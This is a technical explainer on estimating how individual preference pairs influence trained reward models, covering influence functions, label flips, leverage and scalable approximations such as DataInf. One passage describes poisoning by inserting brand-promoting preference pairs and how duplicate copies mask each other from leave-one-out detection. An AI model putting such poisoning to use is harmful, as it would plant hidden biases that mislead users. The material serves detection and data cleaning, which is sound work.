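# Estimating the influence of individual preference pairs on trained reward models

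## What does it mean for one preference pair to influence a reward model?

A reward model is a neural network that scores a language model's responses, with higher scores for the responses people would prefer. Developers train it on comparisons, in which a labeler (a person or another AI system) reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Training adjusts the network until its scores agree with most of those marks. Developers then use the scores to train an assistant, so a flaw in the comparisons can affect the assistant's behavior.

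Training sets hold tens or hundreds of thousands of comparisons, and some matter far more than others. Training data attribution, the branch of machine learning that traces a model's behavior to the examples responsible for it, offers ways to estimate how much each comparison matters. An estimate can only be right or wrong under a particular definition of "how much it matters", and researchers use several.

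### How preference pairs train a reward model

A preference pair is a prompt, two responses and a label marking which response was preferred. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025), one of the few direct studies of influence in reward models, writes it as a tuple (x, y⁽⁰⁾, y⁽¹⁾, z), where z is 0 or 1 and indicates the preferred response. For a sense of scale, *RewardBench 2* (2025), a paper on testing reward models, describes training them on one set of 270,000 pairs labeled by GPT-4o and another of 80,000 drawn from existing datasets.

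The network usually starts as an ordinary language model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard construction, in which a small linear layer maps the model's internal state at the end of the response to a single number, the score r(x, y). Some reward models are large, such as the one in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which is built on a language model with 72 billion parameters.

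To turn labels into scores, training relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical account of paired comparisons that Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalized in 1952. It assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

The reward margin, m, is the preferred response's score minus the rejected response's score, and the loss on a pair is −log σ(m). When the two scores are equal, the loss is log 2, about 0.693, as *OR Else* (2026) notes, and it approaches zero as the margin grows. At a margin of 2 the loss is 0.13; at −2, where the model scores the rejected response higher, it is 2.13. Each pair pushes the parameters toward a wider margin in proportion to 1 − σ(m), which is 0.12 in the first case and 0.88 in the second. A pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore pushes very little.

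Statisticians have long used the Bradley–Terry formula, which reward models also use, to rank tennis players and, more recently, chatbots. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that each player in a ranking has a separate score, while a reward model computes all scores with one shared function, including those for prompts absent from the training data. Training on a comparison of two recipes therefore changes parameters that also score medical advice. Applying results about Bradley–Terry rankings to reward models requires accounting for these shared parameters.

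Developers use the trained reward model to improve another language model, called the policy. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to produce responses that score well. A simpler procedure, rejection sampling, generates several responses to each prompt and fine-tunes the policy on the highest-scoring ones.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same pairs and skips the separate reward model. It keeps the loss above and replaces the score with an implicit reward,

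β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)],

where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives the response, π_ref(y|x) is the probability under a frozen reference model, and β sets the scale. A pair then acts on the policy directly. Findings about DPO bear on reward models because the loss has the same shape, but the parameters in question generate text and do not merely score it. There are also generative reward models, which write a critique before giving a score. The version in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) learns by reinforcement learning, so the pairwise loss, and much of what follows from it, does not apply.

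### Removing, flipping and adding a pair

Influence is a counterfactual comparison between the model that training produced and the model it would have produced from slightly different data. The change to the data can be removing the pair, flipping its label, or adding another pair.

A small example shows how much these differ. Suppose five labelers compare responses A and B, and three prefer A while two prefer B. If nothing else in the data bears on these responses and the model can match the votes exactly, it gives A a 60 percent chance of winning. The table shows what happens when one vote for B changes.

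| Change to the data | Votes for A and B | Chance that A wins | Score of A minus score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 and 2 | 60% | 0.41 |
| Remove one vote for B | 3 and 1 | 75% | 1.10 |
| Flip that vote to A | 4 and 1 | 80% | 1.39 |
| Add another vote for B | 3 and 3 | 50% | 0 |

A developer thinking of deleting a suspicious pair needs to know the effect of removing it. A developer thinking of correcting its label needs to know the effect of flipping it, which is larger here because a flip removes a vote for one side and adds a vote for the other. The effect of adding a pair matters to someone buying new labels or worried about tampering.

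Most of the literature concentrates on removal. The leave-one-out effect of a pair z on a quantity f is

f(model trained without z) − f(model trained on all the data).

*CUPID* (2025), which concerns robot training data, defines removal this way and defines addition as the reverse, with a new example added to the dataset. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (Nguyen, Seo and Oh, 2023) also examines a looser version of addition, which skips retraining and instead measures what changes when the finished model gets one more training step on the example.

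The sign of an influence score is easy to confuse because papers define it differently. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) subtracts in the opposite order from the definition above, so a positive score there is a negative one here. The terms "harmful" and "helpful" are safer to rely on than the sign. A pair is harmful if including it in training raises the loss on trusted comparisons, so that removing it lowers the loss, and helpful if including it lowers the loss.

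### The quantity that changes

The definition leaves f open, and the choice of f can determine whether a pair looks important. The usual choice is the loss on a validation set, a collection of comparisons that the developer trusts. Min and colleagues built two validation sets, one with 2,629 pairs in which the preferred response was helpful and short, and another with 171 pairs in which it was helpful and free of flattery. A training pair that rewards long-windedness could be harmful when measured on the first set and make no difference on the second, so a claim that a pair is harmful needs to name the validation set.

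Influence can also be measured on the difference in score between two particular responses. A pair about an obscure tax rule may change that difference considerably for one tax question and leave the average validation loss unchanged. A pair's effect on rankings can differ from its effect on scores, because a ranking changes only when the score difference changes sign. If response A scores 0.05 higher than response B, a shift of 0.1 against A reverses their order, but if A scores 3 higher, even a shift of 1 does not.

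Developers mostly care about the policy's behavior, which is the furthest removed from the pair. The pair alters the reward model, the altered scores change the policy, and the policy then produces different responses, which the reward model scores in turn. *RL-IF* (2026) examines the last step in a toy game called FrozenLake, using 256 retraining runs to measure the effects of deleting data when later data may change along with the policy. Estimates that accounted for the changing data had a correlation of 0.69 with the measured effects, compared with 0.54 for an older method, TracIn. The standard error on the TracIn figure is 0.17, so the difference could be due to chance. The experiment contains no preference pairs, but the feedback it isolates occurs whenever a policy learns from its own responses.

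There is more direct evidence that a reward model that scores better on benchmarks need not yield a better policy. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared a reward model from the Skywork family with a general language model acting as judge. The reward model did better on RewardBench 2, but policies trained on preference data labeled with its scores were significantly worse in early experiments. If a whole reward model can score better and still produce a worse policy, a single pair that helps on a validation set may not improve the policy either. DPO has a similar problem. Lambert points out that DPO often lowers the probability of both responses in a pair and lowers the rejected one further, so a growing margin does not mean that the policy has become more likely to write the preferred response.

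### Why nobody retrains once per pair

Measuring the leave-one-out effect directly means deleting the pair, retraining, and comparing the two models. This is feasible for one pair, but measuring every pair in a set of 100,000 takes 100,000 training runs. If each run took just two hours on one GPU, the total would be 200,000 GPU hours, about what Melikidze and colleagues used for their entire project, including failed experiments. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, call one retraining per example infeasible at the scale of large language models. Researchers therefore turned to influence functions, which estimate the effect from a model that has already been trained.

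Retraining without the pair is expensive, and the result also depends on chance. The new parts of the network start from random values, and the data is processed in a random order. Many developers pass over the data only once, so each pair enters a single update, and the random seed determines when in the run that update happens. Two runs on identical data therefore produce different models, and a difference between a run with the pair and a run without it may have nothing to do with the pair.

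Melikidze and colleagues measured how much the scores of an eight-billion-parameter reward model vary between training runs. Across five seeds, its average score on RewardBench 2 had a standard deviation of 0.011. On the benchmark's "Ties" portion, which they interpret as a test of subtle differences in preference, the standard deviation was 0.072. With the seed held fixed, these fell to 0.004 and 0.008, and the remaining variation came from the hardware. Suppose deleting one pair changes the average score by 0.001, a generous guess for one pair among many thousands. Detecting a change of that size at two standard errors, with seeds varying freely, would take nearly a thousand runs with the pair and as many without it.

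Raw scores vary even more, though some of that variation may not affect predictions. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports on ten reward models with the same frozen base and the same training data. The variance of the ten models' scores for a single response ranged from 3 to 14 across responses. But the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on differences between scores, so two models whose scores differ by the same constant on every response make identical predictions. The experiment does not show how much of the variance would remain in the differences between scores.

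Nguyen and colleagues compared the effect of individual training examples with the noise between training runs in small image classifiers. They trained on sets of 150 and 500 images, with and without individual examples, repeating each training ten times. In most cases the noise swamped the effect of the example. Consistent effects were rare, though every experiment contained some. These proportions should not be assumed to hold for reward models, which start from a pretrained network and so leave less to chance than models trained from random weights. But it is still important to check whether an influence score would hold up under a new random seed.

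Researchers have responded by defining influence in several ways. One definition is the average effect over many training runs. Another fixes every random choice and considers how this particular model would have differed, which *MAGIC* (2025) calls single-model attribution. This effect can in principle be computed exactly, but the result holds only for one seed. Mlodozeniec and colleagues instead define influence as a training example's effect on the whole distribution of outcomes. In their small regression task, removing one data point changed the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary far more between runs. A preference pair with a similar effect would seem unimportant if only the average were measured, even though it strongly affected how repeatable the reward model was.

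### Influence and quality

A correct label can have more influence than a wrong one, so a large influence is not by itself a sign that something is wrong with a pair. Suppose a hundred labelers compare A and B, ninety vote for A and ten for B, and A really is the better response. Removing one of the ten mistaken votes raises A's chance of winning from 90 to 90.9 percent. In the earlier group of five, removing one of the three correct votes lowers it from 60 to 50 percent. The correct vote has eleven times the influence of the mistaken one because it is one of only five votes, not one of a hundred.

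In the larger group, a mistaken vote counts for more than a correct one, since removing a correct vote shifts the result by only a tenth of a point. This fits a conjecture by Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), who trained a small reward model on pairs of summaries in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*. They speculate that helpful pairs bring new information about some context, while harmful ones pull against the consensus of the data, but they did not test this separately. Even if they are right, the arithmetic shows that a dissenting pair can pull hard against a large enough consensus and still change the result only slightly.

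A preference pair can also conflict with other pairs without being a labeling error. Labelers may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each for a sensible reason. As Fang and colleagues explain, no set of scores can reproduce such a cycle. A Bradley-Terry reward model therefore has to fit at least one of the three comparisons badly.

Three kinds of preference pair deserve suspicion. A mislabeled pair has the wrong response marked as preferred. For example, when a user asks for the boiling point of water at sea level, one response gives 100 °C, the other gives 90 °C after two friendly paragraphs, and a hurried labeler picks the friendly one. A duplicated pair appears more than once, perhaps because a developer merged two public datasets that both contained it. A deliberately inserted pair is meant to steer the model, and it could do so without containing anything false. Someone who wants an assistant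 to recommend a particular brand of painkiller might add a pair in which the preferred response names the brand and the rejected one gives ordinary advice.

The leave-one-out effect can understate the influence of duplicated pairs. Suppose that the two votes for B in the group of five are copies of a single judgment. Removing either copy raises A's chance of winning by 15 points, but removing both raises it by 40, which is more than the sum of the separate effects, 30. This problem is known as masking because each copy partly masks the effect of the other, and it worsens as the number of copies grows. Sindlinger and colleagues list the tendency to miss such group effects among the objections to using leave-one-out as a target. Masking matters most for inserted pairs. If an attacker adds twenty versions of the painkiller pair, a developer who tests the removal of one leaves the other nineteen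 in place.

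## How is the influence of one pair calculated?

Influence functions use calculus to estimate a pair's leave-one-out effect without retraining the model. They calculate how fast the trained model would change if the pair's weight in the training loss changed by a tiny amount. Deleting the pair reduces its weight to zero, so multiplying that rate by the change in weight gives an estimate of the effect.

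Influence functions come from robust statistics, the study of how far unusual observations can distort an estimate. Frank Hampel introduced them in 1974, and Dennis Cook and Sanford Weisberg developed them for regression in the early 1980s. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought them to modern machine learning.

### From a pair's weight to the validation loss

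Let ℓ(z, θ) be the loss on pair z when the model has parameters θ. Training on n pairs looks for the parameters θ̂ that minimize the average loss, R(θ). Now give pair z a little extra weight, ε, so that training minimizes

R(θ) + ε ℓ(z, θ).

The best parameters now depend on ε. Wherever the minimum lies, the gradient there is zero:

∇R(θ̂(ε)) + ε ∇ℓ(z, θ̂(ε)) = 0.

Because this holds for every small ε, the derivative of the left side with respect to ε is also zero. At ε = 0 that derivative is

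H (dθ̂/dε) + ∇ℓ(z, θ̂) = 0,

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R. It describes how sharply the training loss curves around the trained parameters. Solving for the response gives

dθ̂/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ̂).

The vector −∇ℓ(z, θ̂) is the direction in which pair z pushes the parameters. Multiplying it by H⁻¹ enlarges the push in directions where the training loss rises slowly and shrinks it where the loss rises quickly, because a large move there would raise the loss on other pairs too much.

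The last step is the chain rule. If V is the validation loss, the influence score of pair z is

I(z) = dV/dε = −∇V(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ̂).

Each pair has weight 1/n in the average, so removing one corresponds to ε = −1/n, and the estimated leave-one-out effect on validation loss is −I(z)/n. Adding a second copy corresponds to ε = +1/n. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) points out that, in a first-order estimate, adding and removing a pair have effects of equal size and opposite sign.

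With this sign, a positive score marks a harmful pair. Min and colleagues use the same convention for reward models, and Fein and Aranguiz-Dias prune the pairs with the most positive scores. But *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), which concerns text classifiers, adds another minus sign, so its positive scores mark helpful examples.

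### The gradient and curvature of a preference pair

Nothing so far depends on the kind of model. For a reward model the loss is −log σ(m), where m is the reward margin. Let g be the gradient of the margin, which is the gradient of the preferred response's score minus the gradient of the rejected response's score. Then

∇ℓ = −(1 − σ(m)) g.

The factor 1 − σ(m) is small for a pair the model has learned confidently, so the formula gives a small effect for removing that pair.

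For a single validation pair v, the influence score of training pair z becomes

I(z, v) = −(1 − σ(m_v)) (1 − σ(m_z)) g_vᵀ H⁻¹ g_z.

The first two factors are large when the model fits the validation pair and the training pair badly. The product g_vᵀ H⁻¹ g_z compares the parameter changes that would widen the two margins. Suppose the chosen response in the validation pair is a plain correction and the rejected one is flattery, but in the training pair the labeler chose the flattering response. Widening one margin tends to narrow the other, so the product is negative, the score is positive, and the training pair counts as harmful.

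Koh and Liang tested whether the formula needs all these parts, using a logistic regression that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the factor for training loss, the formula overestimated the influence of many images that the model already classified well. Without H⁻¹, it rated every training image of a 7 as helpful for classifying a 7 and every image of a 1 as harmful, although many of the harmful images were 7s whose shapes made the model less confident that the test image was a 7. A method that omits H⁻¹ could make the same mistake on preference data if two correctly labeled pairs on one topic prefer good responses with very different styles.

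The curvature that one pair contributes to the Hessian has two parts:

∇²ℓ = σ(m)(1 − σ(m)) g gᵀ − (1 − σ(m)) ∇²m.

The first part is never negative. It is largest when the model scores both responses equally and shrinks as the margin grows, so confidently learned pairs constrain the parameters only weakly. The second part comes from the curvature of the network. It can have either sign, and it is zero if the score is a linear function of the parameters.

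### Removing a pair versus flipping its label

A flip takes the weight 1/n away from a pair and gives it to the same pair with the label reversed. Koh and Liang show that the method covers such replacements, including changes of label, by subtracting the old gradient from the new one. The reversed pair has margin −m, and its gradient is σ(m) g. The difference is

σ(m) g + (1 − σ(m)) g = g.

The change in the gradient does not depend on the margin. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proves this identity for reward models as an extension of its main result, which concerns DPO with a simple class of policies. If the reward is linear, g is a fixed difference between two sets of features, so a flip shifts the gradient by the same vector throughout training. In a neural network, g changes as the parameters change, so the identity holds only at one set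 of parameters at a time.

To first order, removing a pair moves the parameters by −(1 − σ(m)) H⁻¹g/n, and flipping it moves them by −H⁻¹g/n. Both moves are in the same direction, but their lengths can be very different. The table gives both lengths as multiples of the length of H⁻¹g/n.

| Reward margin | Probability of the labeled preference | Removal | Flip | Flip relative to removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
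| −2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 1 | 1.1 times |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 2 times |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 1 | 8.4 times |
| 2.94 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 | 20 times |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 1 | 56 times |

When the model is 95 percent confident in a pair's label, flipping the label moves the model about 20 times as far as removing the pair. Removal has little effect because the pair contributes only a small gradient to the loss, whereas flipping the label creates a pair that the model gets badly wrong, which produces a large gradient.

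Sorting a dataset by removal score can put mislabeled pairs near the bottom of the list. If a model has fitted such a pair and now ranks the worse response higher by a wide margin, the pair's removal score will be close to zero, even though correcting the label could change the model a good deal. A developer who intends to correct labels should instead rank pairs by the estimated effect of flipping the label, which is the removal estimate divided by 1 − σ(m) and takes no extra computation.

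### Leverage in a linear scoring head

The estimate can improve when the language model stays frozen and training adjusts only the final linear layer. The score is then wᵀφ(x, y), where φ(x, y) is the vector of frozen features for the prompt and response and w is the vector of weights. If d is the preferred response's features minus the rejected response's features, the margin is wᵀd and its gradient g is d. Fitting the reward model becomes logistic regression on these feature differences.

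Bradley-Terry rankings have the same structure as linear reward models. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) represents each match as a vector with 1 for one player, −1 for the other and 0 everywhere else. A linear reward model uses a feature difference in place of that vector, so the formulas for deleting a match apply directly to deleting a preference pair.

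The standard deletion formula goes back to Pregibon (1981), in *Logistic Regression Diagnostics*. Write p for σ(m), and let A be the sum of p(1 − p) d dᵀ over all training pairs, which is n times the Hessian. Removing pair i changes the weights by approximately

−(1 − pᵢ) A⁻¹dᵢ / (1 − hᵢ), where hᵢ = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) dᵢᵀA⁻¹dᵢ.

The numerator is the ordinary influence estimate, and hᵢ is the pair's leverage. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) derives the formula by taking one Newton step from the current weights, using the loss without pair i. This step would land exactly on the minimum if the loss were quadratic. The ordinary estimate still includes the removed pair's curvature in the Hessian, and dividing by 1 − hᵢ corrects for that.

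Leverage runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the fit to a pair depends on that pair alone. It is near 0 when many other pairs have similar feature differences, because those pairs also constrain the weights, and near 1 when almost no others do. Without regularization, the leverages add up to the number of independent weights, so for a head with 4,096 weights the average leverage is about 0.04 with 100,000 pairs and 0.2 with 20,000. The correction for a typical pair is about 4 percent in the first case and 26 percent in the second.

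Removing a confidently learned pair usually has little effect, but it can have a large one if the pair's leverage is high. Suppose that a pair is the only one on its subject, that no other pair affects its weight, and that a mild penalty on large weights stops its margin at 2.94, where the model is 95 percent sure. Removing the pair returns the weight to zero, so the margin, which depended entirely on that pair, falls by the full 2.94. The ordinary estimate of this fall is only 0.775. The pair's leverage is 0.737, counting the penalty's curvature in A, and correcting for it gives an estimate of 2.94, which matches the actual fall.

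A pair's leverage depends on the factor p(1 − p) as well as on how unusual the pair is. The SAS statistics manual *The LOGISTIC Procedure* warns that leverage can drop sharply when the fitted probability is below about 0.1 or above about 0.9. An unusual pair can therefore have low leverage if the model scores its two responses far apart.

For most pairs in a large dataset the correction is small, and Park and colleagues leave it out of their method because it made little difference in their experiments. Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026) show in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* that, in the setting they study, a typical influence shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the dataset size n grows, while the error of the corrected leave-one-out formula shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/n^1.5. But the error from treating a nonlinear model as linear can be as large as the influence itself.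 Their main theorems assume fewer parameters than training examples, which fits a linear head on a large dataset. The paper suggests that the linear approximation is a bigger concern than the deletion formula once training changes the network's internal layers.

### A worked example with two items

The smallest Bradley-Terry problem has two items, A and B, and one unknown, the gap between their scores. If A wins 60 of 100 comparisons, the fitted gap is ln(60/40) = 0.405 and the model gives A a 60 percent chance of winning. Each comparison contributes 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 to the curvature, for a total of 24.

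Removing one of A's wins reduces the gap. The ordinary estimate of this fall is the pair's push, 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, divided by the total curvature, which gives 0.0167. Refitting gives a gap of ln(59/40), a fall of 0.0168. If the win is flipped instead, 1 replaces 0.4 in the calculation, and the estimated fall is 0.0417. The true fall, to ln(59/41), is 0.0415. The estimated effect of flipping the win is 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 times that of removing it.

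Now suppose there are only five comparisons and A has won four. The gap is ln 4 = 1.386, and the total curvature is 5 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.8. Removing A's one defeat leaves only wins, so widening the gap always lowers the training loss a little further. The true gap therefore goes to infinity, while the estimate predicts a rise of only 1.0.

| Record of A | Change to the data | True change in the gap | Ordinary estimate | With leverage correction |
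|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 wins, 40 losses | Remove a win | −0.0168 | −0.0167 | −0.0168 |
| 60 wins, 40 losses | Flip a win | −0.0415 | −0.0417 | Not needed |
| 3 wins, 2 losses | Remove a loss | +0.69 | +0.50 | +0.63 |
| 4 wins, 1 loss | Remove a win | −0.29 | −0.25 | −0.31 |
| 4 wins, 1 loss | Remove the loss | Infinite | +1.00 | +1.25 |

The estimate for flipping a label needs no correction because p(1 − p) is the same whichever response is labeled as preferred. Flipping therefore leaves the curvature at the current weights unchanged, so the ordinary estimate is already a full Newton step.

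The approximation is least accurate when a single pair has the most influence. It extends a straight line from the current fit, which is accurate only while the curvature stays roughly constant. Removing one win in a hundred barely moves the gap, so the curvature hardly changes. But removing the only loss moves the gap so far that the curvature approaches zero, and the leverage correction cannot account for that. Breheny similarly warns in the lecture notes *Logistic regression* that deletion formulas are usually good but can be far off when one observation has very large influence.

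In the last case, the estimate gets the size of the change wrong but still identifies the most influential comparison. The estimated influence of the lone loss is four times as large as that of any win, so a developer who sorted the five comparisons by size of influence would look at the loss first. When an estimate is unusually large, it is sensible to remove that pair and refit the model, which is practical for a handful of candidates.

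### Assumptions that a fine-tuned language model breaks

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum, that the loss is smooth and strictly convex (so that there is only one minimum and H has an inverse), and that the change to the data is small. A linear head satisfies all of these assumptions if training includes a penalty on large weights and runs until the weights settle. Training the reward model's internal layers as well violates several of them.

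The training loss may have no minimum. Most preference datasets contain few exact contradictions, so a large network may be able to rank every training pair correctly. Scaling up all its scores then always lowers the loss further, just as widening the gap did for an item with four wins and no defeats. In practice, developers stop training early, often after a few passes over the data. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias trained for three passes, and Min and colleagues for four. At that point the gradient of the training loss is not zero, although the derivation assumed it was. Koh and Liang show that this may do limited harm close to a minimum, because stopping early shifts every example's estimate by roughly the same amount and leaves the comparison between examples intact.

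The minimum, if there is one, need not be unique. Min and colleagues trained about 42 million LoRA parameters on 15,000 pairs. Each pair contributes to the non-negative part of the curvature in only one direction, g, so that part covers at most 15,000 directions and leaves the rest flat. Even a linear head has a flat direction if it includes a constant term, because the constant cancels out of every margin. H has no inverse when some directions are completely flat, and the network's own curvature can make others curve downward. *Steering by Influence* (2026) calls the classical formula undefined under these conditions, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, reports that it performs poorly in practice.

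Researchers usually make two changes to guarantee that the curvature matrix has an inverse. They keep only the non-negative part of the curvature, known as the Gauss-Newton matrix, and add a small constant λ to the curvature in every direction, which is called damping. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias used only damping, with λ = 0.01.

The repairs also change what the formula estimates. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, show that the repaired formula describes a local adjustment. The adjustment starts from the trained model and changes the weight on one example, while penalties keep the parameters and the predictions on the training data close to their original values. The paper argues that this is still useful for finding influential or mislabeled examples, and in one respect better than retraining, because if training stopped early,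 much of what changes on retraining comes from the additional training and not from the missing example. But the repaired formula can poorly predict what happens when a developer deletes a pair and trains again from the original checkpoint.

Damping reduces the estimated influence of rare pairs the most. Suppose one pair in a dataset of 8,500 has a gradient g of length 1, no other pair's gradient has a component in that direction, and the model gives each of the pair's two responses a 0.5 probability of being preferred. The pair then contributes 0.25/8,500, or about 0.00003, to the average curvature. With λ = 0.01, the damped curvature in that direction is about 340 times larger, so the pair's estimated effect on its own margin is about 340 times smaller. Real gradients may be much longer than 1, which would weaken the effect of damping, but the choice of λ can still determine whether an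 isolated pair appears near the top of a list of influential pairs or is missing from it.

The assumption that the change is small usually holds for a single pair, whose weight is one part in many thousands. It becomes doubtful for pairs with high leverage and for groups of similar pairs, whose scores the method adds. The formula also uses only the final parameters and doesn't account for training order, so two identical pairs get identical scores even if one appeared in the first update and the other in the last.

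## How are the calculations made affordable for large reward models?

The influence formula requires a gradient for every training pair and the inverse of the Hessian, and both are unmanageable for a large reward model. The Hessian has one row and one column for each trainable parameter, so a model with eight billion parameters has a Hessian with 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries. One gradient takes 32 GB at four bytes per number, and a dataset of 100,000 pairs requires storing or recomputing one for each pair. Researchers have found several ways to reduce these demands, but most of them lose some accuracy.

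### Restricting the calculation to LoRA weights

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a model while keeping its original weights frozen. It adds the product of two thin matrices to each chosen weight matrix and trains only the thin matrices. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights, while the two matrices LoRA adds at rank 16 have about 131,000 in total.

Influence calculations can use gradients for the LoRA weights alone. In the one-billion-parameter reward model that Fein and Aranguiz-Dias trained, this shrinks each gradient to about 1.2 million numbers. In the eight-billion-parameter model that Min and colleagues trained, it shrinks each gradient to 42 million numbers, or 160 MB. Leaving out the other weights doesn't make these calculations less accurate, because both teams trained only the LoRA weights. A developer who trained every weight would have to fit a LoRA version as a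 stand-in, and the influence scores would describe that version rather than the original model.

The Hessian is still too large to store. At four bytes per entry, it would take up 5.8 TB for the smaller model and 7,000 TB for the larger one.

### Conjugate gradient

The formula does not need the inverse Hessian itself, only its product with a validation gradient. If g is the gradient of the loss on one validation pair, the product is the vector x that solves

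(H + λI) x = g,

where λ is the damping constant. The conjugate gradient method finds x without ever writing H down. It starts from x = 0 and moves x along a series of directions. For each direction p it needs the product Hp, which software can compute by differentiating twice: once to get the gradient of the training loss, and again to get the derivative of that gradient's dot product with p. The algorithm uses Hp to decide how far to move, works out how much of g remains unexplained, and chooses a new direction that does not undo the earlier moves. When the remainder is small or the budget of steps runs out, it stops. The influence of any training pair z is then −x·∇ℓ(z), a single dot product.

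Fein and Aranguiz-Dias solved one such system for each of 100 validation pairs and averaged the resulting scores. Solving the systems separately shows which validation pairs a training pair affects. If only the average matters, averaging the 100 validation gradients first and solving a single system gives the same result with less computation, because the calculation is linear in g.

The paper's version saves time by estimating each Hp from a new random batch of 20 of the roughly 8,500 training pairs. But conjugate gradient relies on H staying the same at every step, and when H changes, later steps can undo the progress of earlier ones. The paper does not report how close its solutions came to the exact ones.

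### DataInf

Kwon, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *DataInf*, replaced the iterative solution with a formula made entirely of dot products. Let vᵢ be the gradient of the loss on training pair i. DataInf first substitutes the average of vᵢvᵢᵀ for the Hessian, which avoids second derivatives. It then replaces the inverse of an average with the average of the inverses:

[(1/n) Σᵢ vᵢvᵢᵀ + λI]⁻¹ ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ (vᵢvᵢᵀ + λI)⁻¹.

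Each matrix on the right has a simple inverse, (1/λ)[I − vᵢvᵢᵀ/(λ + vᵢ·vᵢ)]. If u is the gradient of the validation loss, the influence score of pair k becomes

I(k) ≈ −(1/λ) [u·v_k − (1/n) Σᵢ (u·vᵢ)(vᵢ·v_k)/(λ + vᵢ·vᵢ)].

The first term compares the pair's gradient with the validation gradient. The second term gives less weight to directions that many other pairs' gradients share. Software applies the formula to each layer separately and adds the results, so it ignores curvature between layers.

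The sum over i is the same for every pair, so one pass through the data can collect it into a single vector, and a second pass can take that vector's dot product with each gradient. The work therefore grows in proportion to the number of parameters, not its square or cube. Kwon and colleagues timed the calculation of 4,500 scores for a text classifier on one GPU. DataInf took 13 seconds, LiSSA (an older iterative method) took 70, and the exact formula took 11,279. LiSSA also failed to converge in many of their tests.

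Both of DataInf's approximations can distort the scores of preference pairs. The average of vᵢvᵢᵀ matches the non-negative part of the Hessian only if labels are distributed as the model predicts. For a pair whose label has predicted probability p, the true curvature has a factor of p(1 − p), but DataInf's version has (1 − p)². DataInf therefore understates the pair's curvature by a factor of 19 when the model is 95 percent confident in the label, and overstates it by a factor of about seven when the model ranks the pair wrongly with a margin of −2. As a result, pairs that the model gets wrong dominate the estimated curvature, which could shrink the scores of a group of mislabeled pairs that all push the model in the same direction.

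DataInf swaps the average and the inverse, which weakens the discount for shared directions. Suppose 100 training pairs have gradients of length 1. Fifty push in the same direction, perhaps toward longer responses, and each of the others pushes in a different direction. With λ = 0.1, inverting the average matrix exactly gives a push in one of the rare directions 5.5 times the weight of an equal push in the shared direction. DataInf gives it 1.8 times the weight. A method that ignores curvature would weight the two equally, so in this example DataInf's correction is in the right direction but much too small.

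Kwon and colleagues prove that the worst-case error from the swap grows with the square of the number of parameters in a layer, so they recommend DataInf for LoRA. They also compared DataInf's scores with the exact ones on a smaller language model, RoBERTa-large. On one dataset, with LoRA at rank 1, the correlation was 0.64, compared with 0.50 when curvature was ignored and 0.45 for LiSSA. The correlation generally fell as they raised the rank from 1 to 4. Min and colleagues used rank 16 on a much larger model, where computing the exact scores for comparison is infeasible.

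### Compressing the gradients

DataInf has to compute every gradient twice because storing them takes too much space. For 100,000 pairs, Min and colleagues would have needed 15.6 TB. They compressed each gradient with a method called OPORP (one permutation, one random projection), which works as follows:

1. Shuffle the 42 million numbers in the gradient, using the same shuffle for every pair.
2. Multiply each number by +1 or −1, chosen at random once and then reused for every pair.
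3. Divide the result into 65,536 equal bins and add up the numbers in each bin.

The dot product of two compressed gradients equals the original dot product on average. Adding numbers together during compression creates cross terms, but their signs are random, so they tend to cancel. The typical error is about 1/256 of the product of the two gradients' lengths. An error of this size changes a cosine similarity of 0.1 by about 4 percent, but it can easily reverse the sign of a similarity of 0.002, so scores close to zero are unreliable.

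Compression shrinks each gradient from 160 MB to 256 KB, and the full set from 15.6 TB to 24.4 GB. For 100,000 training pairs and 1,000 validation pairs, computing and compressing the gradients took 11.1 hours and calculating the influence scores took another 92 seconds, compared with 28.8 hours for ordinary DataInf. A developer who wants to try another validation set can reuse the stored training gradients, whereas ordinary DataInf has to process the whole dataset again. In an experiment on flattering responses, the scores from compressed gradients stayed close to those from ordinary DataInf, with a correlation of 0.93. This correlation reflects only the error added by compression, because both sets of scores share DataInf's approximations.

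### EK-FAC

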